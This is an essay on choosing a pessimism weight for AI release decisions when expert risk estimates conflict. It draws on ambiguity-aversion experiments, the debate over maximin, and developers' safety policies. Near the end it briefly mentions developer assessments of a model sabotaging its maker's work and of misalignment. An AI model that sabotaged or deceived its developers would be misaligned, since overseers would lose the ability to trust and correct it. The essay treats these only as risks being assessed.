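A preference for known odds doesn't always mean an alpha above 0.5. It does in the two-colour problem because the range of possible probabilities is centred on 50%. Away from 50%, a person's choices may reflect the range they have in mind more than their pessimism.

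The other 83 people in Burghart and colleagues' experiment became more averse as the good outcome became likelier, even though the screen stated the limits of every range. The shape of the range explains this result less easily. The researchers modeled it by letting alpha vary linearly with the chance of winning 60 francs in the menu's unambiguous option, and they again found two groups.

| Chance of the good outcome | Alpha, 43% of the 83 people | Alpha, 57% of the 83 people |
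|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 99.9% | 1.80 | 1.25 |

The figures in the last row come from extending the fitted line well beyond the range of most of the choices. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the good outcome is 99.9% likely, so the pattern suggests that these people would give nearly all the weight to the worst case. But a weight can't exceed 1, so the straight line can't hold all the way to 99.9%, and for the first group it already passes 1 at 70%. Burghart and colleagues describe the extreme corners of their results as extrapolations.

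Other reasons for caution are that most participants showed no such trend and that the bad outcome was a prize of 20 francs. People may also have ignored part of the range shown on the screen. Someone who trusted its upper end less when the odds were good would appear to have a rising alpha even if their alpha was constant.

### Losses, and rare losses

A catastrophe is a loss, and people seem to treat ambiguous losses differently from ambiguous gains. Dimmock and colleagues also asked people to imagine losing $15 if they drew a purple ball. This time 40% preferred the unknown box and 34% the known one, and the estimated alpha was 0.46. They used no real money for this question and assumed people perceived as much ambiguity about losses as about gains.

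l’Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017) found a similar difference among almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. The students were averse to ambiguity about gains in every country, but much less so about losses.

The difference between the survey's alphas for gains and losses is large enough to change some release decisions. A regulator could describe the same release as a likely gain or as an unlikely loss. If the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 25%, the alpha for gains gives a weighted probability of 14.1%, and the alpha for losses gives 11.6%. With a limit of 12%, the regulator would reject the release if it were described as a gain and allow it if it were described as a loss.

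An alpha below 0.5 doesn't mean that people would welcome ambiguity about a rare disaster, however. For a loss, alpha falls on the upper end of the range, so the matching probability becomes

m = (1 − δ) × π + α × δ.

A person now prefers known odds whenever alpha is greater than π. If π is 1 in 1,000, anyone with an alpha above 0.001 prefers the known odds. The unknown risk has far more room to be higher than 1 in 1,000 than lower, so even a fairly optimistic person would rather face the known risk. This fits l'Haridon and colleagues' finding that attitudes shift with probability for losses as well as gains.

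The same formula shows that these estimates can be badly wrong for rare events. With the survey's alpha of 0.46 for losses and its δ of 0.40, someone would treat an ambiguous 1-in-1,000 loss like a known 19% chance, because the formula makes the range run from 0.06% to 40% whatever evidence there is that the loss is rare. There is no reason to expect a δ estimated from boxes of coloured balls to describe what experts know about an AI model. If evidence about the model gave a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, the same alpha would produce a weighted probability of 0.75%. At most, then, alpha carries over from these experiments to AI, and the range has to come from other evidence.

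Few experiments have tested rare events directly. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu say this is partly because people have little reason to think hard about a tiny chance of winning or losing a small amount. In their own experiment, participants could win €300 or lose €300 that the researchers had given them.

In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) offered people insurance against very unlikely losses, with a lot of money at stake. Many would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more, which is consistent with disliking ambiguity about rare losses. But people's worry affected their offers much more than their estimates of the loss's probability did. An alpha calculated from those offers would partly measure worry, which has no separate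 term in the formula.

### Insurers and officials

Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* cites studies from 1989 and 2002 that found that managers and actuaries (who calculate risks for insurers) have the same general aversion to unknown probabilities as students.

Berger and Bosetti tested 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. A little over half were climate negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or research. They could win €50 by guessing the colour of a ball, but only one participant in 50 would play for real money. Each participant compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three alternatives, and chose which colour to bet on.

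| Alternative to the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| One expert says all the balls are red, another says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| A coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all black | 24 | 41 | 15 |

The middle row most closely matches the problem of conflicting forecasts. Participants read that both experts were experienced and had excellent records, but just over half still preferred the known urn. Among 189 Italian university students who faced the same choices, 62% preferred the known urn to the urn the experts disagreed about, and 70% preferred it to the unknown mix.

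Of the 46 people who avoided the unknown mix, 22 were indifferent to the coin toss, where the chance of winning is exactly 50%. People who avoid the coin-toss urn may just be struggling with a two-step calculation, but these 22 could evidently do the arithmetic and still disliked the missing probabilities.

These choices show whether a person's alpha is above or below 0.5, but not by how much. The typical official's alpha was above 0.5. The conflict was also symmetric, since each expert favoured one colour and the participant could bet on either. Forecasts of 0.1% and 25% for the risk of an AI catastrophe lack that symmetry, and an official deciding on a release has no equivalent of betting on the other colour.

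### From small bets to other people's lives

Using any of these numbers for AI requires assuming that alpha stays the same when the stakes rise from $15 to millions of lives. An earlier working paper, *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), offers a little evidence for this over small amounts. It found constant relative ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that if every payoff doubles, the amount people will give up to avoid ambiguity doubles too. A constant alpha has the same property. But the payoffs were sums that researchers could afford to pay, and even many doublings of €15 would not be comparable to an outcome that nobody can recover from.

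Measured attitudes are somewhat related to decisions outside the laboratory. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports that people who tend to treat all uncertain events as fifty-fifty are less likely to own shares or a private business. Ambiguity aversion, the attitude closer to alpha, was only weakly related to owning shares. Since it predicts so little about what people do with their own savings, it probably would not predict much about their judgments on AI.

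In most of these experiments people bet for themselves, whereas a developer or regulator imposes a risk on people who had no say. *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments* (Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues) comes somewhat closer, using a game in which a group succeeds only if its members together contribute enough. In theory, people who consider only the worst case should contribute more when the odds are ambiguous. In a representative Spanish sample of 1,500 people, ambiguity had no effect on average.

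The result is evidence against assuming that the general public would apply maximin to a shared danger. It is weaker evidence about a regulator, because the players were protecting their own interests as well as everyone else's, and their choices depended on what they expected the rest of the group to do. In a closer test, people would choose between a known risk and an ambiguous one, first for strangers only and then for themselves. Even if alpha were the same in both cases, that would not settle whether public decisions should follow it.

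## Can any particular value be justified, or only chosen?

Experiments show what weight people put on the worst case when they bet for themselves. But a regulator who applies a weight to everyone's safety needs a reason for it, and a developer whose model fails because of that weight will want to hear the reason. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued for an alpha of 1, 0.5, or slightly above 0.5. Some critics think every such weight is irrational.

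### Looking only at the worst case

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. He didn't recommend it for most decisions, only for those that combine three features:

- The people deciding can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can't trust the ones they have.
- They care little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
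- The alternatives could turn out in a way that they could hardly accept.

Rawls was thinking of people choosing the basic rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used the same conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle. Suppose one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and another leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds and don't much need the extra $50, it would be foolhardy to try for the $100. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, and argued that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions.

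The law professor Matthew Tokson makes a similar case for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that policymakers have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. He argues that when a technology poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and he considers AI a prime example.

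But Tokson asks for much less than maximin would require. He supports basic safety requirements for developers, like those in California's SB 1047 bill. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers thought the lost benefits would outweigh the harm. A strict follower of maximin wouldn't weigh those benefits, and would prefer a ban to safety requirements if the ban had the better worst case. Tokson's reasons for taking the high estimates seriously would fit any alpha well above 0.

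### Sunstein on maximin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a persistent critic of the maximin rule in regulatory policy, though he doesn't reject it completely. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He lists four conditions under which it is attractive, but under two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating the danger anyway. The other two are that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and that nobody can assign probabilities at all.

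Sunstein has since weighed four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown:

- **It is trivial.** If avoiding a possible catastrophe costs almost nothing, we should obviously avoid it. Real precautions are rarely that cheap.
- **It assumes infinite aversion to risk.** Economists said this of Rawls, because maximin would sacrifice any gain, however likely, for a slightly better worst case. Sunstein replies that "however likely" presupposes the probabilities that are missing. He concedes that the objection has some force when the probability has known bounds, such as 0.02% and 0.05%.
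- **Unknown probabilities don't exist.** Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that one could infer such numbers from the behaviour of his two Labradors, and the dogs would still not know the odds.
- **Unknown probabilities are rare.** Regulators can usually give at least a range. Sunstein finds this the most forceful of the four, but he thinks that exceptions arise and that we are living with some of them.

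The point about rarity matters most here, because anyone who can supply L and U already knows more than Rawls assumed. Rawls, Gardiner and Tokson also discuss the older maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes. Setting alpha to 1 in alpha-maxmin is less extreme, because it treats a range of 0.02% to 0.05% as a 0.05% risk, so a defence of the older rule doesn't automatically support an alpha of 1.

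### Rawls's conditions and frontier AI

Frontier AI meets the condition about missing probabilities only in part. Tokson himself argues that experts can estimate the chance of extinction by estimating the probability of each step towards it and multiplying those probabilities. For example, they can use the misbehaviour of existing systems to estimate the chance that a very capable AI would be misaligned, and extinctions caused by invasive species to estimate the chance that humans would then die out. The more convincing these estimates are, the less reason there is to use maximin.

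Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic adds a difficulty. Maximin puts all the weight on U, so the dispute shifts from alpha to whom to admit to the panel.

People could hardly accept human extinction. But the condition compares options, so it is met only if withholding a model avoids outcomes that bad. Sunstein notes that new technologies sometimes promise "miracles", which may be the opposite of worst cases. If a model had a credible chance of stopping a pandemic that would otherwise kill millions, withholding it would have a terrible worst case too. And a regulator who withholds one company's model can't guarantee any minimum outcome if other companies release similar ones.

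The condition that little is lost by forgoing the gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But the loss depends on the decision. A month's delay for extra security tests may sacrifice very little. Withholding a model only slightly better than those already on sale sacrifices more, though perhaps not much. Giving up advanced AI altogether could sacrifice an enormous amount, and anyone who thinks it could cure major diseases will not consider the gains unimportant.

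Even where the conditions hold, they don't single out an alpha of 1. If someone cares little about the gains and greatly about the catastrophe, B in the release formula is tiny compared with C, so the risk limit T is close to 0. Suppose the catastrophe is 99,999 times as bad as the benefit is good, and the credible range runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The risk limit is then 1 in 100,000 and the break-even weight is about 0.009, so someone who puts 1% of the weight on the worst case reaches the same verdict as a follower of maximin.

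If the gains matter more and the limit is 1 in 2,000, the break-even weight is about 0.50. The choice of alpha then affects the decision, but Rawls's condition no longer holds. His argument therefore supports withholding in extreme cases but doesn't give a value of alpha for other cases.

Sunstein's most damaging example is a society that applies maximin to everything. It faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser ones, some with a 90% chance of happening. After paying to eliminate even one of the potential catastrophes, it might have no money left to prevent a very bad hazard that is almost certain. A regulator could avoid this by using an alpha of 1 only for AI, but would then have to explain why AI should be treated differently from the other hazards.

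The precautionary principle doesn't supply a weight either. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, says states should apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", which suggests that they may consider the cost. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured the core of precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. If that is right, "be precautionary" doesn't correspond to any particular weight from 0 to 1.

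Some people who favour an alpha of 1 may also have a different concern. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. People who hold the second view need a lower limit or a different rule, because alpha has no effect on a known risk.

### Permission to be cautious

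The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a milder position with an example from health care. Ayan and Bashir, both 20, have a disease that will leave them severely disabled, with a lifetime well-being of 30 each. A cure would raise this to 80. An established treatment has a 50% chance of curing them both and otherwise does nothing. A new treatment would also cure both or neither, but the evidence shows only that its chance of success is between 20% and 80%.

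The established treatment gives each of them an expected well-being of 55. For the new one, the lowest expected value is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40, and the highest is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70. With an alpha of 0.6, its score is

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52.

This is three points below the established treatment, as if the new one had a known success rate of 44%. A health official with this alpha would choose the established treatment even if its side effects reduced each patient's well-being by two points.

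Voorhoeve reaches this position in three steps. Rationality doesn't require anyone to invent precise probabilities that the evidence doesn't support. Without them, one can still calculate a range of expected values. And it is permissible to give the lower end of that range more weight than the upper end.

Voorhoeve picks 0.6 for illustration and doesn't derive it from these steps. The new treatment scores 70 − 30 × α, so it would be 0.3 points worse than the established one at an alpha of 0.51 and 12 points worse at 0.9. He claims only that it is permissible to accept some loss to avoid the ambiguity.

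To get closer to a number, Voorhoeve starts from citizens' attitudes to their own prospects. He argues that policymakers should respect these attitudes when they are reasonable, but that policymakers usually know only the general pattern. He reads the research as showing that people are commonly either averse to ambiguity or neutral about it, and that few like it. A modest aversion, with an alpha somewhat above 0.5, would then be a fair compromise.

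The evidence is less clear-cut than this, since 38% of Dimmock and colleagues' American respondents preferred the box with the unknown mix. The new treatment also differs from a model release, because Ayan and Bashir would bear the treatment's risk for their own recovery. A release exposes people all over the world to a risk, while its developer and paying customers may get most of the benefit.

On Voorhoeve's view, it also matters that one disaster would strike everyone. Suppose the new treatment were instead certain to cure exactly one of the two patients, with the chance that it is Ayan again between 20% and 80%. Each patient's own prospect would still score 52, but their combined well-being would be 110 whichever of them recovered. When they recover or stay ill together, the total could be 160 or 60, which scores 104 at an alpha of 0.6. Ambiguity then counts against the policy for the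 group as well as for each person. A global catastrophe has the same structure, which gives a cautious regulator another reason to dislike the ambiguity, though not a reason for any particular alpha.

### Can a permission bind a regulator?

Voorhoeve's argument shows that a regulator can use 0.6 without being irrational, but not that using 0.5 is a mistake, because he counts neutrality as reasonable too. Suppose the credible range is 0.1% to 25% and the limit is 14%. The weighted probability is about 12.6% at an alpha of 0.5 and 15.0% at 0.6, so the model passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.6. If the regulator uses 0.6, the developer can fairly object that a reasonable regulator could have approved the model, and the regulator can reply that caution was allowed but not that it was required.

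The appeal to citizens' attitudes could go further towards justifying a particular value, because a duty to respect those attitudes would oblige the regulator to follow them. But the regulator would then have to use whatever average a careful survey of attitudes to shared catastrophic risks produced, whether 0.5 or 0.8. For now, the argument supports a vague range that starts just above 0.5.

The British government faced a decision like this in 2009, when it had to decide how to prepare for a new strain of H1N1 influenza (Voorhoeve 2019, *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*). Buying enough antivirals and vaccine for the whole population, along with other measures, would cost £1.2 billion, or 1% of that year's health budget. On Voorhoeve's position, a government may spend more against a threat like this than against an equally deadly but well-measured one, such as traffic accidents, but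 the position doesn't specify how much more.

### The sure-thing objection

Some economists deny that people have even this permission. They appeal to the sure-thing principle, an axiom of ordinary expected utility theory. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some state of the world, that result should not affect which one you prefer.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), a draft of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), uses one of Ellsberg's urns to explain the problem. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Each bet pays 10 if it wins. The table shows what the bets are worth to someone with an alpha of 0.75 who thinks every mix is possible.

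| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Value at alpha 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 5.00 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

This person prefers a bet on black to a bet on red. If yellow also wins in both bets, they prefer the bet that includes red. The sure-thing principle forbids this switch, because yellow pays the same amount whichever bet they choose. Any alpha above 0.5 produces the same pattern.

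Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the consequences over time are absurd. Suppose the person holds the bet on red or yellow, worth 6.67, and someone offers to tell them for free whether the ball is yellow and then let them switch from red to black. If they learn that it isn't yellow, they will switch, because black now has a chance of at least 1/3 and red might have none. They can foresee this, so accepting the information amounts to holding the bet on black or yellow, which they value at only 5.00. They would therefore pay up to 1.67 not to be told. A regulator with similar preferences could have a reason to turn down a free safety test.

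The person could avoid this by sticking to the original plan. But then, on learning that the ball isn't yellow, they would bet on red if they had earlier paid to include yellow, and on black if they hadn't. The payment can't be recovered and yellow has been ruled out, so neither should affect the bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of letting sunk costs influence a decision.

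An alpha of 0.5 passes the test in this urn but fails it in some others. Suppose the proportions of all three colours are unknown. A bet on yellow is then worth 5, so adding yellow to a ticket with no winning colours raises its value by 5. A bet on red and a bet on red or yellow are also worth 5 each, so adding yellow to a bet on red doesn't raise its value. If the objection succeeds, it therefore counts against all fixed weights, and the only sure way to avoid it is to use a single probability for everything.

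Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the odd implications reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Voorhoeve concludes that we can't satisfy every attractive principle at once, and that people may reasonably give up the sure-thing principle to avoid inventing probabilities. I think both replies make the rule defensible, but a regulator who relies on them should still promise in advance not to refuse safety information.

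Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that avoiding ambiguity feels sensible out of habit. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may have rigged it, so caution about unknown odds protects people, and they carry that caution over to urns that nobody has rigged. AI regulation is closer to ordinary life in this respect, because developers choose much of the evidence that regulators see. Regulators therefore have good reason to distrust a low estimate from an interested party, but they can respond by adjusting the estimate, without any pessimism weight.

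### Alpha as a probability

A regulator who rejects alpha still needs a single probability between L and U. Thomas Strat's interpretation of the weight, from about 1990, seems to provide one. In *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, Strat (2013) describes a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10, one pays $20, and the last is hidden. A spin costs $6. The average prize is $5.50 if the hidden sector pays $1 and $7.40 if it pays $20.

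Strat asks how likely it is that the carnival's owner, rather than a friend of the player, chose the hidden prize. If that probability is alpha, a spin is worth $7.40 − $1.90 × alpha, and the game is worth playing when alpha is below about 0.74. Strat proves that the same reasoning always gives the weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values.

For a release, α becomes the probability that the true risk is U, and 1 − α the probability that it is L. The weighted probability q is then the overall chance of catastrophe, and a regulator who relies on it is maximising expected utility. This also removes the reason for using a range. Regulators who can defend a 70% chance that the risk is 1.5% and a 30% chance that it is 0.1% can report a single risk of 1.08%. If they can't defend the 70%, calling α a probability doesn't justify setting it at 0.7.

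A fixed alpha also fits this interpretation badly when the options include a bet that pays off if catastrophe occurs. The unfavourable case for that bet is the 0.1% risk. The 0.1% and 1.5% risks can't both have a 70% probability, unless the regulator's choice affects which risk is the actual one.

Attackers respond to safeguards by looking for the weakest one. Strat recommends assuming the worst when an adversary controls the situation, and he allows a separate probability for each source of ignorance. A regulator could therefore use a pessimism weight near 1 for whether attackers will find a known type of flaw, and a lower weight for whether a model has dangerous goals. This is the best argument for a high weight on part of the risk, but it depends on facts about attackers that the regulator could also build into the estimates.

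Strat admits that his assumption is unjustified, and *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) notes that he gave no axioms for a constant weight. His interpretation would give a value for the weight only if we had evidence of how often ambiguity resolves badly.

### Equal weights

When there is no such evidence, symmetry suggests an alpha of 0.5. Schubert (*On ρ in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, 1995) objects that picking any single value for Strat's probability goes beyond the evidence. He proposes treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an expected-utility maximiser the same result as 0.5. He restricts this to cases where nobody has evidence about the value, neither an adversary nor the decision-maker controls the outcome, and the decision-maker cares about both gains and losses.

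Sunstein's objection to assuming equal probabilities applies here. If we have no reason to think one value is likelier than another, we also have no reason to think they are equally likely. The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the risk is between 0.1% and 25%. If we spread our belief evenly over alpha, the average risk is about 12.6%, and there is less than a 4% chance that the true risk is below 1%. If we instead spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a risk between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%, the average risk is 4.5%, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.18. A 5% limit would therefore permit the release under the second method but not the first.

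A defender of 0.5 can reply that possibilities added between the worst and best outcomes don't change the rule's result, though they can change an ordinary average. In Strat's example, adding $2 to the hidden sector's possible prizes lowers their average from $9 to $7.60, while an alpha of 0.5 gives $10.50 both times. But adding $50 would raise the 0.5 figure to $25.50. Strat concludes that both methods introduce a bias and that there is no basis for preferring either.

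A better argument for 0.5 comes from minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. In the example with a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, release is worth 0.9 at best and −0.5 at worst. Withholding the model could mean missing out on 0.9, while releasing it could mean ending up 0.5 worse off, so the rule recommends release. In a choice between releasing and withholding, the rule always gives the same verdict as an alpha of 0.5, without assuming that the two ends of the range are equally likely.

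An alpha of 0.5 and minimax regret can disagree when there are more than two options. For example, a third option might be a limited release that halves both figures, to 0.45 and −0.25. An alpha of 0.5 still favours the full release, by 0.2 to 0.1, but minimax regret favours the limited one, because its largest regret is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Someone might also object that the two mistakes aren't equally bad, because imposing a harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. So the argument gives a definite number only for a choice between two options, and only for people who regard the two mistakes as morally alike.

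### What decision theory leaves open

The economist Charles Manski has long favoured minimax regret, but he doesn't claim that reason requires it. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that almost all decision theorists accept strict dominance, but that decision theory has no ranking of expected utility, maximin and minimax regret by how intelligent they are. They call choosing among these criteria a "metachoice" that comes before the decision itself and expresses the decision-maker's preferences.

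Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that when no policy dominates, a planner can call a choice "reasonable" but not optimal. The planner could claim optimality by accepting a single theory and rejecting its rivals, but Manski thinks this claim would be fragile. For AI, accepting a single theory would mean treating either the skeptics' 0.1% or the concerned group's 25% as the truth.

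Manski wants society to specify what counts as welfare and researchers to specify which possibilities remain open. Choosing alpha isn't part of the researchers' job, because two people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about alpha. Their disagreement can still be more than a matter of taste, because people can give reasons for a criterion, some better than others, without being able to prove that everyone must accept it. Manski, for example, gives reasons for minimax regret, such as that it is based on how far a decision could fall short of the best one.

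### Fiat and convention

If no value can be justified to everyone, somebody has to choose one. In the crudest case, a regulator announces a number for a particular release and gives no reason. Whenever the limit lies inside the credible range, the regulator can work out the break-even weight first, pick a weight on whichever side gives the verdict they want, and present that verdict as the result of a formula.

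A public convention is less arbitrary, even if nobody can derive its exact value. A town has good reasons to set a speed limit around 50 kilometres an hour rather than at 5 or 200, but they don't decide between 45 and 50, so that choice is arbitrary. The town picks a number, announces it before anyone drives, applies it to everyone and changes it if the accident figures justify it.

A convention for alpha could work the same way. The people setting it might start at 0.5 because they regard the two mistakes as alike, then move up somewhat because the public dislikes ambiguity about shared dangers. They could reject 1 because they couldn't afford to apply it to every hazard. These reasons would support 0.6 about as well as 0.65, but a value of 0.05 or 0.99 would need a much stronger defence.

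One way to test whether a regulator takes those reasons seriously is to check whether it applies them consistently. A regulator that uses a weight of 0.9 for AI and 0.5 for a new pathogen should be able to name a relevant difference between them. Attackers adapting to an AI model's safeguards might count, as might most of the evidence coming from the company seeking approval, provided that the risk estimates don't already allow for this. Higher stakes don't count, because the risk limit already reflects them.

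The weight needs review because the reasons for it can change. A survey might show that people's attitudes to a shared catastrophe differ from their attitudes to small bets, or experience might show that risks usually turn out to be near the bottom of the early ranges. The regulator should then change the weight only for future releases. If it could change the weight for a release already under consideration, the convention would not stop it from choosing a value to fit a verdict.

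People can also keep following a convention after the reasons for it no longer apply. Manski criticises the usual statistical tests in medicine, which favour an established treatment unless a trial provides strong enough evidence against it. The tests treat the two possible errors differently and ignore how much harm each would do, yet researchers apply them routinely. An alpha of 0.6 could become routine in the same way if regulators published only the weighted probability. People might then take 15% for a measurement of the danger, when it is a weighted average of expert estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

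## Who sets the weight for AI, and who should?

None of the developers' policies discussed below states a pessimism weight, or any other rule for weighing a high estimate of risk against a low one. Published accounts of the EU's code of practice and California's AI law don't mention such a rule either, though a less prominent technical standard could contain one. Someone still has to choose a weight whenever the risk limit falls inside the credible range. At present, the company that wants to release the model usually makes that choice, and does so implicitly when it decides what counts as an acceptable risk or an adequate safety margin.

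### Policies without probabilities

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is prepared to accept. Meta scored highest on these criteria, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

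Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent but didn't say how likely it would have to be for them to hold a model back. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These definitions help set the size of the loss, C, but don't give a risk limit to compare with the weighted probability q. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned AI because it considered its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

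None of the twelve companies documented how it chose its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned asking outsiders or the public. The scores cover only what companies put in writing, so some may have unpublished internal limits. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards. It sets a pessimism weight in the same way.

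### What an "acceptable level" leaves open

OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest overall scores, have both published new policies since that evaluation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI commits to deploying a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" after allowing for "appropriate safety margins". Its staff use a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

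Two assessors could follow this wording and still disagree about a release. Suppose the credible range is 0.1% to 1.5%, the limit is 1%, and both assessors have a central estimate of 0.5%. Each multiplies that estimate by a safety margin and compares the result with the limit. The table also shows the alpha equivalent to each margin.

| Safety margin | Figure compared with the limit | Equivalent alpha | Verdict |
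|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.29 | release |
| 1.5 times | 0.75% | 0.46 | release |
| 2.5 times | 1.25% | 0.82 | withhold |
| 3 times | 1.5% | 1 | withhold |

Here, a margin of 1.5 is slightly less pessimistic than the neutral weight of 0.5, though it sounds cautious. The same margin would correspond to a different alpha for a model with a different range, so a company that always used 1.5 would treat its models inconsistently.

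OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This corresponds to an alpha of 1 for that question. Crossing a threshold calls for stronger safeguards, and someone must still judge whether they work well enough to release the model. Suppose a model with the capability would add a 2% risk, and the safeguards would remove between 50% and 95% of it. If the capability is treated as present, the remaining risk is between 0.1% and 1%. With a limit of 0.4%, the break-even alpha is 0.33, but OpenAI's policy doesn't specify what alpha to use when judging the safeguards.

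OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is no more specific. It commits OpenAI not to deploy highly capable models until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI (2026) says the framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

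In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, the company instead explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Comparing benefits with risks is closer to the reasoning behind the risk limit T, but two people who agree on the benefits, the harms and the range can still disagree about alpha.

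In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model hadn't, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, so as not to rely on that judgment alone. In the cases OpenAI describes, it had resolved similar doubts by treating the threshold as crossed. If both companies stated a pessimism weight, outsiders could tell whether they interpreted their evidence differently or applied different levels of pessimism to it.

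Verbal probabilities cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states in its headings that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000. The phrase could also describe the top of a range, its middle, or a figure that already includes some caution.

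A company can become stricter without outsiders learning which of its judgments changed. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security". He added that no safety incident prompted this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports on the delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The passage is consistent with Anthropic having raised its upper estimate of the danger, given that estimate more weight, or lowered the risk it would accept.

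### What laws and codes require

According to GovAI, the companies' own policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Stelling and colleagues describe SB 53 as requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing risk. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

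This arrangement gives companies a reason to stay vague. A developer that published an alpha of 0.7 and then used 0.5 would plainly have broken its own rule, while one that promised "appropriate safety margins" could defend almost any margin. A law that fined companies both for failing to state a weight and for departing from it would remove that advantage.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with SB 53. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The framework gives figures for the size of the harm, but it uses the word "material" instead of a minimum probability. If estimates of the risk run from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the developer has to decide whether the higher estimate makes the risk material.

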